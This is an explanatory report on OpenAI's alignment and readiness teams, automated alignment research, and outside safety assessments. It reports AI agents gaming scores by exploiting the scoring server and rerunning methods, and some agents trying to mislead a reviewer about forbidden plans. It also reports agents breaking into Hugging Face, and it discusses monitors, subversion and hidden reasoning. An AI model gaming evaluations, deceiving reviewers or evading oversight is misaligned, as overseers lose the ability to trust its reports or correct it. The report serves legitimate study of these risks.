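Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a reward model from 5,000 pairs of answers, then used that reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, a commercial model. On average, the assistant did about as well as one trained with Anthropic's human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding. Another Anthropic reward model graded the answers, so the comparison depends partly on how reliable its grades are.

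The researchers also designed a task that ICM should fail. They arbitrarily defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than chance, because this preference was not part of the model's concept of a good poem. The method can bring out a concept the model already has, but people still have to specify any unusual preferences. Wen and colleagues therefore expected people to write the principles and use scalable oversight to check how the model interpreted them.

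*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation of why methods like ICM work: they favour labels that are easy to describe together using the pretrained model, which discourages the model being trained from learning accidental details. This explanation also implies a risk, since a mistaken view of the world can be coherent too.

### When the model finds the wrong concept

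In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (February 2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues put several label-free methods through harder tests. They also tested whether a model trained on easy problems would generalize to hard ones. Fabien Roger of Anthropic worked on both this paper and the ICM paper, so at least one of the researchers was testing an approach he had helped develop.

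In one test, the model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem, and the prompt mentioned that somebody agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This distraction lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding unnecessary punctuation to one solution usually changed the results by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2. The researchers suspected that the model was more sensitive to agreement than to punctuation, so the methods were more likely to identify agreement instead of truth.

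Another test used public statements that fact-checkers had rated. When the researchers asked which statements were factually correct, almost all the methods gave answers that matched the speakers' politics better than the facts. A company that used these methods to identify true statements might end up with a classifier of political opinion.

Detecting rare dangers was also difficult. The researchers gave the methods training sequences of computer commands, 99% or 100% of which were safe, and tested whether the methods ranked safe sequences above malicious ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, no label-free method scored above 0.75. Training on easy problems scored 0.87 with a large model but only 0.67 with a small one.

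The methods also failed to detect questions without a factual answer. Their confidence was about as high for political opinions as for mathematics. Combining several methods helped in some cases, but none was reliable across all the tests.

Canavan and colleagues did not test weak-to-strong training itself, so their results don't refute the 2023 paper. They also left out ICM, though they included a less compute-intensive method that had produced labels about as accurate as ICM's. Some of their datasets were artificial, particularly the mixture of mathematics and politics.

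Their most serious concern was that a developer might not notice a failure. Their example was using a label-free method to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways that people would miss. Nobody would have correct answers to compare against, and the method could appear to work until it missed something catastrophic.

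## The automated alignment researcher

An unnoticed failure would do the most damage in the last part of Superalignment's programme, when an AI system would take over alignment research. Once the team had a roughly human-level system, they planned to run it with vast amounts of compute. Each version would help align the next until the series reached superintelligence.

### The 2023 plan

Leike told the podcast 80,000 Hours that the team would start at human level because nobody knew how to align a system vastly smarter than people, and perhaps nobody alive could work it out. Aligning the next model was a much easier problem, he said. If people could solve it, a system as capable as they were should be able to solve it too, and the process could repeat. Each generation would have to be trustworthy enough to do research on the next, so one bad judgement early in the series could affect every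 model that followed.

OpenAI divided the work on the first system into three parts:

1. Training: the team would rely on scalable oversight and its research on generalization.
2. Validation: automated searches would look for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model.
3. Stress-testing: researchers would deliberately train misaligned models and check that their methods caught them.

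Leike told Filan that he expected to automate the work task by task, and that he wanted AI systems to do 99% or 99.9% of it. The last few per cent matter a great deal. If the AI's share takes none of people's time, they can finish ten times as many projects by doing 10% of the work on each, and a hundred times as many by doing 1%.

He divided the tasks into ordinary machine learning work, such as setting up and running an experiment, and questions specific to alignment, such as which experiment would most improve scalable oversight. He thought the rest of the field would automate the first group anyway, and that his team's job was to automate the second.

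Validation was meant to catch a system that only appeared to be helping. A power-seeking system could recommend alignment methods that gave it, or a later model, more freedom. It might also learn to pass any test that researchers used in its training. Leike therefore wanted some tests kept out of training, and his main candidate was interpretability. For the stress tests, he suggested training a model to do something harmless, such as running a Python function that does nothing, without the other safeguards detecting it.

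### The objection and Leike's replies

A system that could do all this might already be dangerous. It would have to be creative, able to plan, and very good at thinking about how AI systems go wrong. Filan asked Leike whether anyone who had aligned such a system would have any problems left for it to solve. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, wrote in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* that a human-level AI researcher sounded dangerous even if it couldn't do every human task, and that the team would probably meet some of the problems of superintelligence on its first step.

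Leike replied that this depended on the order in which models acquired their skills, which nobody could know in advance. Researchers could measure how well a model could lie or copy itself out of the company's computers, and compare this with how much it helped with alignment. A model that was good at research but bad at escaping would be worth using.

Leike also doubted that the system needed long-term goals. People could give it small tasks, such as reading a paper and suggesting the next experiment, and combine the results. Filan objected that nobody can choose the next experiment well without the larger aim in mind. Leike answered that researchers could put the aim in the prompt and rate each suggestion as it came. They would then never have to train the system on the outcome of a four-year project. This would probably make it less capable, but he thought the team could accept that because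 the automated researcher, unlike a commercial chatbot, had no competitors.

The other half of the objection is that a system good enough for alignment research could also speed up AI development in general. Leike told 80,000 Hours that his team was not trying to build a good machine learning researcher and did not want one to arrive sooner. He said others would build one, and he wanted to be ready to use it. He told Filan that training a large model took months, during which the existing system could work on alignment.

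He added that if automation helped both kinds of research equally, alignment would gain more because fewer people worked on it. Whether this is right depends on what "equally" means. In a field with 100 alignment researchers and 1,000 capabilities researchers, making everyone ten times as productive would leave alignment research a tenth the size of capabilities research. Giving each group 10,000 AI researchers would make them nearly equal, at 10,100 and 11,000. Leike's argument holds only in something like the second case, which requires a company to give alignment about as much compute as capabilities research. According to Kahn's sources, OpenAI was turning down much smaller requests from Leike's team within a year.

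Research ability evidently did not arrive long before dangerous abilities. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two months before the company announced that it had an automated "research intern". That doesn't prove that the plan could never have worked.

### Anthropic's agents and the weak supervisor

The first detailed test of the idea came from Leike's new employer. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike and Kirchner, gave AI agents the problem of training a strong model with a weak supervisor.

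Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 each received a separate workspace and a vague starting point, such as looking inside the model or giving some training examples more weight. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared findings on a forum. A remote server stored the correct answers and returned the performance gap recovered (PGR) for each attempt. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer.

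After five days and a combined 800 hours of work, the nine agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.97, compared with 0.23 for the two human researchers. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

That difference is partly due to the set-up. Two people working eight-hour days for a week put in 112 hours, and these two were adjusting published methods while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could also submit unlimited attempts for scoring, so they could gradually fit their methods to the test questions. Even so, a gain from 0.23 to 0.97 is hard to attribute to extra hours alone, particularly as the best method also worked on other tasks.

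One of the agents' methods shows the sort of idea they had. It estimates how often the weak supervisor is wrong on different kinds of example, then combines its label with the strong model's own opinion. Say the strong model thinks there is a 70% chance that answer A is better, but the supervisor chooses B, and on examples like this the supervisor is right 60% of the time. The two ways of ending up with the label "B" have these weights:

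- A is better and the supervisor is wrong: 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28
- B is better and the supervisor is right: 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18

The chance that A is better is therefore 0.28 ÷ (0.28 + 0.18), or about 61%, and the method corrects the label accordingly. It trains the strong model on the corrected labels, uses the improved model to estimate the supervisor's errors again, and repeats the process once. This method had a PGR of 0.78.

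Wen and colleagues wrote that they spent far less time understanding and checking such ideas than they would have spent inventing them. This gives some support to Leike's belief that research is easier to evaluate than to do, on which he had based much of his plan, though the researchers had a score to help them. They expected agents rewarded only for results to eventually produce ideas that people could not easily check.

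They also found that the agents did worse when made to follow a fixed sequence of steps than when left to organize their own work. The agents left to organize themselves ran small experiments to test an idea before committing to it. Leike, who had suggested splitting the work into small, separate tasks, expected this to lose some capability, but a company in a hurry will be tempted not to accept the loss.

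The agents repeatedly tried to raise their scores without solving the problem. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the weak supervisor. In coding, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. In an extreme case, an agent trained many copies of a model that differed only by chance, kept the one with the best score and used it to train the next generation. Agents also used the scoring server to work out correct answers. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found new ones. Anthropic said it had detected and disqualified the offending entries.

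The researchers tested whether two of the honest methods also worked in mathematics and coding. They allowed changes to the settings but not to the methods.

| Method | PGR in mathematics | PGR in coding |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' best | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| The agents' second best | 0.75 | Worse than no improvement |

On coding, the best method still scored about twice as high as the best method the human researchers had tuned. The second method relied on the strong model's untrained opinions, which were much worse on code.

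The attempt to use the agents' work on a commercial model failed. Anthropic applied one method to Claude Sonnet 4 with its normal training system, but the improvement was half a percentage point, too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as the label-correcting method, which scored 0.78, well below the best. The strong model's judgments on the commercial data were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspected that they had elicited those judgments too crudely, so the trial leaves open whether the best method would have done better.

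### Ten failures with scores

The agents next worked on faults in a model's behaviour. In March 2026, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had described an agent that reduced problems such as sycophancy and political bias with little human help. In August, a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), set teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to work on ten faults in small open models, one fault at a time.

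An agent read earlier research, wrote a short paper describing its method, and submitted the code to an AI monitor. If the monitor approved, the agent trained the model for about half an hour and sent it to be scored. The rules forbade copying the behaviour of a stronger model. Each team could continue for up to 48 hours.

For each of the three to five tests of a fault, the researchers calculated:

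gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

They combined the results with a geometric mean, which a low score on any one test lowers more than it would an ordinary average. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three tests would have an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%.

| Fault | What the model does | Gap closed by the best method |
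|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Under pressure, says something it knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% |
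| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful action for a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to the user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The leading methods also improved results for all ten faults on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. This is better evidence than a high score on a single test, but the largest of these models had only about 14 billion parameters, probably far fewer than a leading commercial model.

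Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but they used too few questions to detect drops smaller than roughly 11 to 13 points. Alongside the improvements, scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in half of them. A company would probably hesitate to release a model that had become noticeably worse at doing what users asked.

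#### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked for ideas from 28 people who had each worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and written a paper on one of the faults. They had up to eight hours for each idea and produced 30, covering seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic reported that the agents had closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%.

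The paper does not treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers submitted an idea and never saw how it performed, while the agents could see their scores and try again. Most research ideas need fixing after the first experiment, so the researchers were at a serious disadvantage.

The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods. Scores vary somewhat by chance, so the highest probably reflects luck as well as merit. The paper added that researchers at leading laboratories might have done better with more time and resources. It proposed that people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

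A second experiment tested the human ideas more fairly by letting the agents develop them. It compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. So experienced researchers added little by suggesting where to start, at least on problems with a published literature the agents could read.

#### Cheating and a stronger model

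A monitor searched the agents' work, including their written reasoning, for suspected cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed each suspicious case in full and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 (2.4%). In 26 of them, an agent ran the same method again, hoping for a luckier score. In eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the cheating produced a winning method. Chen and colleagues warned that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might evade it.

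The paper's last experiment comes closest to the 2023 plan because the agent was slightly less capable than the model it was aligning. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. With around 2,400 examples, it brought the model to 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

However, it was optimizing for that same audit, while Anthropic's training had to prepare the released model for everything else users might ask. The early version had also already received some alignment training. The experiment shows that a weaker model can improve a stronger one where people have a good way to measure the fault, but Leike's bootstrapping has to work where they don't have one.

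Neither study goes that far. In both, researchers chose problems with a numerical score, and the people who built the scoring systems still failed to foresee how agents would exploit those systems. In Leike's terms, the agents could do the machine learning work and much of the inventing, but people decided what to work on and what counted as success.

Research on the automated alignment researcher has moved outside OpenAI, though. One of Superalignment's leaders and one of its researchers worked on it together at Anthropic, and Kirchner continued that work in the August study.

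### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI kept the idea of automating research but widened it beyond alignment. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, Altman set two targets in October 2025. OpenAI was to have a system that could do a research intern's work by September 2026, and one that could do a full researcher's work by March 2028. The Information reported that Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, gave the same dates. The second date is eight months after the deadline OpenAI had given Superalignment.

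On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had met the first target. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the company's agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day its research staff worked. eWeek pointed out that this measures how much work the company hands over to agents, not how many people they could replace. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours still needed someone to intervene.

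In its studies, Anthropic gave agents a few alignment problems and published the methods, scores and failures. OpenAI's announcement described its ordinary research, which is a more realistic setting, but outsiders have less to check.

OpenAI says its system is meant to advance both "deep learning and alignment". The company argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher. It would have the ability, but somebody would still have to assign it alignment work. OpenAI's goal is now close to one that Leike ruled out for the Superalignment team in 2023. He said that building a good machine learning researcher was not the team's job, because he didn't think it would help alignment more than it helped everything else.

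OpenAI has not published how much of its agents' time goes to alignment. It sorts their work by stage, such as writing code, running experiments and analysing results, and an agent writing code might be building a safety test or making the next model more capable. High-level planning makes up very little of the agents' output, so people still choose the balance between alignment and other research, and OpenAI could presumably publish that balance.

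OpenAI concedes that it doesn't yet know how to reach fully automated AI research safely, and that alignment may not keep pace with capabilities. It says it will slow down or stop if it can't make a system safe enough. Superalignment was supposed to prevent that situation by having the alignment methods ready first.

### Interpretability as a check

Interpretability was the part of the plan that might have helped researchers judge whether to trust an automated alignment researcher. Leike thought it was neither strictly necessary nor enough by itself, but that it would be crazy not to try, because researchers can measure every part of an artificial neural network exactly.

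Neural networks are difficult to interpret because they have so many parts. In 2023 OpenAI had GPT-4 examine about 300,000 neurons in the much older GPT-2. For each neuron, GPT-4 read passages of text marked with how strongly the neuron had responded, and wrote an explanation. The researchers tested each explanation by using it to predict the neuron's responses to new text. They found one neuron that responded to subjects connected with Canada. On average the explanations were poor, partly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Leike told Filan that he would be impressed when interpretability revealed something new about a reward model the size of GPT-4.

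OpenAI was still interested in interpretability two years after it closed the Superalignment team. Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, reported that the company's new goal combined its work on reasoning models, agents and interpretability. The monitoring system that OpenAI described that October also scanned models' internal activity for warning signs. It is less clear who took over the team's interpretability projects in May 2024, or how much compute they have had since, so it is too early to call the work either reassigned or dropped.

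Leike also wanted evidence that training had not influenced, a standard that scanning a model's internal activity doesn't fully meet. If developers keep adjusting a model until the scanner stops raising alarms, they may train the model to avoid setting it off.

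## AGI Readiness and the questions it left

While Superalignment's researchers studied how to control very capable AI systems, the AGI Readiness team studied whether OpenAI, governments and the public would be prepared to manage them. Miles Brundage, who led the team, also advised OpenAI's executives and board. He had joined OpenAI more than six years earlier as a research scientist on the policy team.

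By the time he resigned in October 2024, the team had worked on how AI would affect the economy, whether an AI company was ready for the systems it was building and who would check, and whether governments and society were ready.

### Why Brundage left

Brundage gave several reasons for leaving and said it was hard to rank them. He had no time for some research he thought important, and he believed some of it would have more effect if he did it from outside the industry. He also could no longer publish on every subject he cared about, because OpenAI had become so prominent and people examined its output from so many angles. He thought a company could reasonably set some limits on publishing, and he had helped write several versions of OpenAI's rules, but the limits had become too much for him.

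He also wanted to be less biased, and for others to see him that way. He found it hard to be impartial about an organization whose staff he worked with every day, and he thought outsiders were right to question policy ideas from a company with money at stake. For example, he wanted to persuade policymakers that AI was improving quickly and that they should act sooner, but people often dismissed such claims from the industry as hype.

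Brundage's last reason was that he had done much of what he set out to do. He had already told the executives and the board what he thought OpenAI needed to do and where the gaps were. Obsolete quoted a commentator who concluded that the leadership hadn't been listening, since Brundage would surely have had more to tell them later.

That is speculation. Brundage wrote warmly about the company and encouraged other people to work there, but his tone is weak evidence either way. As Obsolete pointed out, even an unhappy employee might be polite, because public criticism could discourage other safety-minded people from joining.

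Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't ready either. He didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial, because those who were unready now might still be ready when it mattered. He thought that would depend on the company's safety culture, on regulation, and on how difficult safety turned out to be. He considered the remaining gaps large enough to occupy him for the rest of his career.

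### Two other members

Rosie Campbell, who testified in court about looking for another job inside OpenAI, had joined in 2021 to help set up safety policies for the service developers use to access its models. She later worked with Brundage on the governance of AI agents, tests for dangerous capabilities, and digital sentience (the possibility that AI systems have experiences of their own).

In her farewell message, she thanked the company for supporting neglected and "slightly weird" policy research. She also asked her colleagues to consider that the current approach to safety might not be enough for the far more powerful systems they expected within the decade.

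The range of her work helps explain how a company can end a project without anyone deciding to. Another OpenAI team would have an obvious use for someone who tests models for dangerous capabilities, but it is much less clear which team would pay her to think about digital sentience.

Steven Adler worked on AI agents before he moved to AGI readiness, according to *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, The Cognitive Revolution's long interview with him. In the interview, he expressed the view that OpenAI's commitments to safety testing had eroded. The host found him even-handed and sometimes charitable towards his former employer.

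Adler announced his departure in January 2025 and called the global race towards AGI a "very risky gamble", as Nolan (2025) reported in *Another OpenAI researcher quits*. He objected to a race among many companies, which OpenAI could not have ended by keeping one small team.

### Economic effects

The team's economists are the easiest members to trace. Pamela Mishkin had led them within AGI Readiness before they moved under OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji. Chatterji, a Duke University professor, had coordinated the Biden administration's $52 billion semiconductor programme.

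By August 2026 Chatterji led about a dozen people, including economists, data scientists and former teachers, and wanted to hire more, according to Mint's *OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, highlights the skill set needed*. The group studied AI's current effects on jobs, how businesses were adopting it and reorganizing, and what more advanced systems might do to the economy. Chatterji said new subjects could quickly become important, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves.

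Economic research counts as reassigned because it has a named owner, staff and a current programme. No other part of AGI Readiness's work has such a clear owner.

OpenAI has also published economic research since the transfer. Its economists contributed to a study of how people use ChatGPT, and in 2025 the company reported that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day.

The best-known related work is *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which tests AI systems on professional tasks. The tasks cover 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. The researchers took them from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. They found that the best models were approaching the quality of the experts' work, and that scores had risen roughly linearly over time. They also released 220 of the tasks and a public grading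 service so that others could use the test.

GDPval measures what models can do, which is only part of what an economist needs to know. Suppose a model can write a property valuation as well as a surveyor. The surveyor's firm might employ fewer people, do more valuations at a lower price, or change very little because its clients still want a surveyor's signature. A test of the finished valuation can't show which of these will happen.

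Neither Chatterji nor Tom Cunningham, then an economist on his team, is among GDPval's authors. Its first author, Tejal Patwardhan, had managed the daily work of OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. GDPval is good evidence that OpenAI measures economically useful abilities, but weaker evidence of what Brundage's former economists were doing.

#### The dispute over unfavourable findings

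Cunningham left in September 2025. He wrote in a farewell message to colleagues that the team was torn between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which drew on Wired's reporting. At least one other team member had left. Anonymous sources told Wired that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish work on economic harms such as job losses and preferred to promote favourable results.

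OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji, and that the team studied disruption as well as benefits.

Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had written in an internal message after Cunningham left that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects, but that it was more than a research institution. It had put AI into the world, so people expected it to take responsibility for the results.

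Under Kwon's argument, a company that takes responsibility for job losses might publish the bad news along with a proposal for helping the workers, or it might withhold the news until it had such a proposal, which could take years. His message, as eWeek quoted it, doesn't make clear which he meant.

Chatterji's reporting line adds to the concern. He answers to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. Lehane worked for President Bill Clinton and is known for his expertise in damage control. His job gives him good reason to care how a study will look to politicians and journalists, even if he never asks an economist to change one.

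However, the evidence against OpenAI is incomplete. Much of it comes from anonymous sources, and neither eWeek nor Gizmodo identified a specific finding that the company had withheld. Friedlander's answer is also incomplete, because a team can publish more than before and still publish selectively. Suppose a team completes ten sound studies, five encouraging and five discouraging, and the company releases all the encouraging ones but only two of the others. Five of the seven published studies would then be encouraging, and readers could not detect the selection by checking those studies for errors.

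Cunningham joined METR, where he measures time horizons, analyzes benchmarks and models recursive self-improvement, according to *Tom Cunningham*, a short staff profile on METR's site. Chatterji's team has also become interested in self-improvement, so economists inside and outside OpenAI are now studying it. But most of the subjects listed in Cunningham's profile concern what AI systems can do, and none concerns what happens to workers, so his move doesn't show that the team's research on jobs continued at METR.

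In 2026 OpenAI launched the Economic Research Exchange to fund independent research on how AI affects firms and workers, according to Republic World's *OpenAI Wants Economists to Study AI's Real Impact on Jobs and Businesses*. Outside economists don't report to Lehane and should find it easier to publish bad news. How much easier will depend on who chooses the projects and whether economists who publish unwelcome results can expect another grant.

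### Checking whether a company is ready

OpenAI gave part of the job of judging its own readiness to a committee, the Safety Advisory Group. In April 2025 the company said it had brought all safety governance under this group, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years, chaired the group, and its leadership was to rotate in one-year terms. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela had just stepped down as head of Preparedness to work on healthcare applications, and OpenAI had divided that team's work among several other teams.

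A rotating chair may bring fresh judgement to each decision, but it also means outsiders must keep finding out who is responsible. Internal review of catastrophic risks had a named owner at that point and counts as reassigned. Its scope is narrower than that of Brundage's role, in which he advised the board on whatever he thought the company needed to be ready.

After leaving OpenAI, Brundage kept working on whether outsiders should believe the company, a question that a company committee can't settle. In his farewell post, he argued that companies cut corners on safety partly because they assume their rivals will and can't check. If each company could prove it was being careful, the others would have less reason to hurry.

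Proof is difficult because the evidence includes trade secrets and information that criminals could misuse. Brundage compared this with arms control, where a country has to show it is keeping an agreement without revealing military secrets.

Brundage later founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of leading AI companies. Its auditors would check a company's safety and security claims against information the public can't see. In January 2026 he and a large group of co-authors proposed four levels of assurance for such audits, from a time-limited audit of particular systems up to continuous checking that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors.

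At AVERI, Brundage works on the same broad subject he worked on at OpenAI. Independent checking therefore counts as having moved outside the company, although OpenAI also has its own programme.

#### Outside testing before 2026

Brundage's earlier teams had started OpenAI's external red teaming, and the company continued to use outside testers after he left. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, the outside tests covered long autonomous tasks, deception, attempts to escape human oversight, planning laboratory work, and hacking. OpenAI also has voluntary agreements with government testers in the United States and Britain, which it described in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

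Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argued in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that external evaluators running such tests often have too little access to the model, too little information and too little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it.

Even with generous access to a model, a tester may learn little about the company that made it. A test can show that a model is good at hacking, but not whether an employee noticed this during training or whether her manager listened to her.

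### The embedded assessments

On 12 September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack and a similar pledge by Anthropic, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Two months later the company signed agreements with the four organizations that are now beginning the assessments. It said the agreements also supported its commitments under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which it and other technology companies had signed that September.

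OpenAI gives the assessors access to some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on the task. According to ITPro, these include saved versions of models from different stages of training, source code, training data, monitoring systems, technical documents and discussions with the staff responsible. The four assignments differ a good deal, according to the announcements Zvi Mowshowitz quoted.

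| Assessor | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; a broader study of monitoring depends on further agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
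| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some |

Apollo has the most clearly defined task. It will assess four claims:

1. Training did not reward models for subversion, meaning secret work against their developers' intentions.
2. Demanding tests do not provoke subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI was using them internally.
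4. If a model did plan subversion, people could detect the reasoning behind it.

Outsiders would struggle to check the first and third claims with only a finished model. They need training records and logs of what models did inside the company, and OpenAI has agreed to provide relevant material. The fourth claim matters because OpenAI relies heavily on reading its models' reasoning. If Apollo found that a model could hide a plan from the monitors, OpenAI would have to reconsider one of its main safeguards.

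#### Talking to staff and publishing

The rules on conversations are stricter than those on data. OpenAI keeps a list of employees who may speak to Apollo. If someone who isn't on the list approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the four organizations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

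Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the missing material affects its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

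Suppose a researcher on the approved list mentions that her team skipped a safety test to meet a deadline. Apollo could look for the gap in the test records and publish what it found there. If there were no records, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm her statement. If OpenAI refused, readers might learn that it had refused to confirm a statement without learning that the statement was about a skipped test.

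An employee who isn't on the list has a harder decision. She might prefer to say nothing, knowing that her employer would hear about the conversation before she could explain what worried her.

#### The critics and OpenAI's answer

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessments were very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. She said such conversations help assessors find their blind spots. She asked people to imagine being an employee who had no Slack and could discuss company information only with approved colleagues.

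Some of the strongest criticism came from former staff. OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers that autumn, including Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information, which they disputed (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

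Balesni recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week. He said he asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised much more, and nobody had a good answer. Both he and Korbak have a grievance against the company, but Korbak knew how such an arrangement worked in practice because he had been the company's technical contact for two groups investigating the Hugging Face attack.

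METR's assignment is also narrower than it wanted. It had proposed a broad survey of misalignment and asked to examine internal incidents, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed study was less extensive. METR can set its own priorities, but only within one training run, so it might never see a model's misbehavior elsewhere in the company.

Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and thought OpenAI had chosen credible partners, but he noted that none of the four would check whether the company followed its own safety rules. This is the biggest gap for readiness. Transluce's first assessment may find that OpenAI's alignment tests are excellent, but it won't show whether managers act on the results. The second, planned for early 2027, may help, because OpenAI intends to include information on how test results affect release decisions.

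OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors may ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list and can use a set procedure to seek confirmation of what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, OpenAI's frontier assurances lead, said the access was deep and covered the tools and models that mattered most for assessing safety claims.

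She has a point about the tools, since unreleased models, training records and monitoring logs are more than outside testers have usually had. But Altman promised access like an employee's, and employees can also ask colleagues what has gone wrong recently.

OpenAI runs the embedded assessments with a named lead, so the task of arranging outside tests counts as reassigned. The company still decides how extensive the tests are. On AVERI's scale, short assessments on agreed subjects seem much closer to the bottom than the top.

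Some outside scrutiny doesn't depend on OpenAI's agreement. In November 2026 California sued the company, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. A court has yet to test these allegations, but it can order a company to produce records, which Apollo and METR cannot do.

### Whether governments and society are ready

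It is much harder to tell who took over Brundage's work on the world's readiness for AGI. The closest candidate is Josh Achiam, whose Mission Alignment team was due to receive some of the AGI Readiness projects and who later became OpenAI's chief futurist. OpenAI never published a list of those projects, so outsiders can't check which ones he continued. Some of the company's dealings with governments appear under its global affairs department, which Lehane runs.

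OpenAI has certainly continued to write about the subject. In April 2026 it published a policy paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, on how governments could manage the economic effects of advanced AI. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει επιβολή φόρου στα ρομπότ και τετραήμερης εργασία* (2026), a Greek news report, summarizes the main proposals:

- A public wealth fund would invest in assets linked to AI and pay the returns directly to citizens, as Alaska does with its oil revenue.
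- Governments would rely less on taxing wages and more on taxing company profits and capital gains, and might also tax automated labour.
- Employers would try a four-day week without cutting pay.
- Workers would keep their benefits when they changed jobs.
- Temporary financial support would begin automatically when measures of disruption reached a critical level.

The automatic support would reach people while they still needed it, because it wouldn't require a new vote during a crisis. For example, a law could provide extra payments whenever unemployment among office workers rose by two percentage points within six months. But this measure could easily miss firms that kept their existing staff and stopped hiring graduates. Chatterji's economists might be able to suggest a better one, which is a reason to publish their findings on job losses as well as on time saved.

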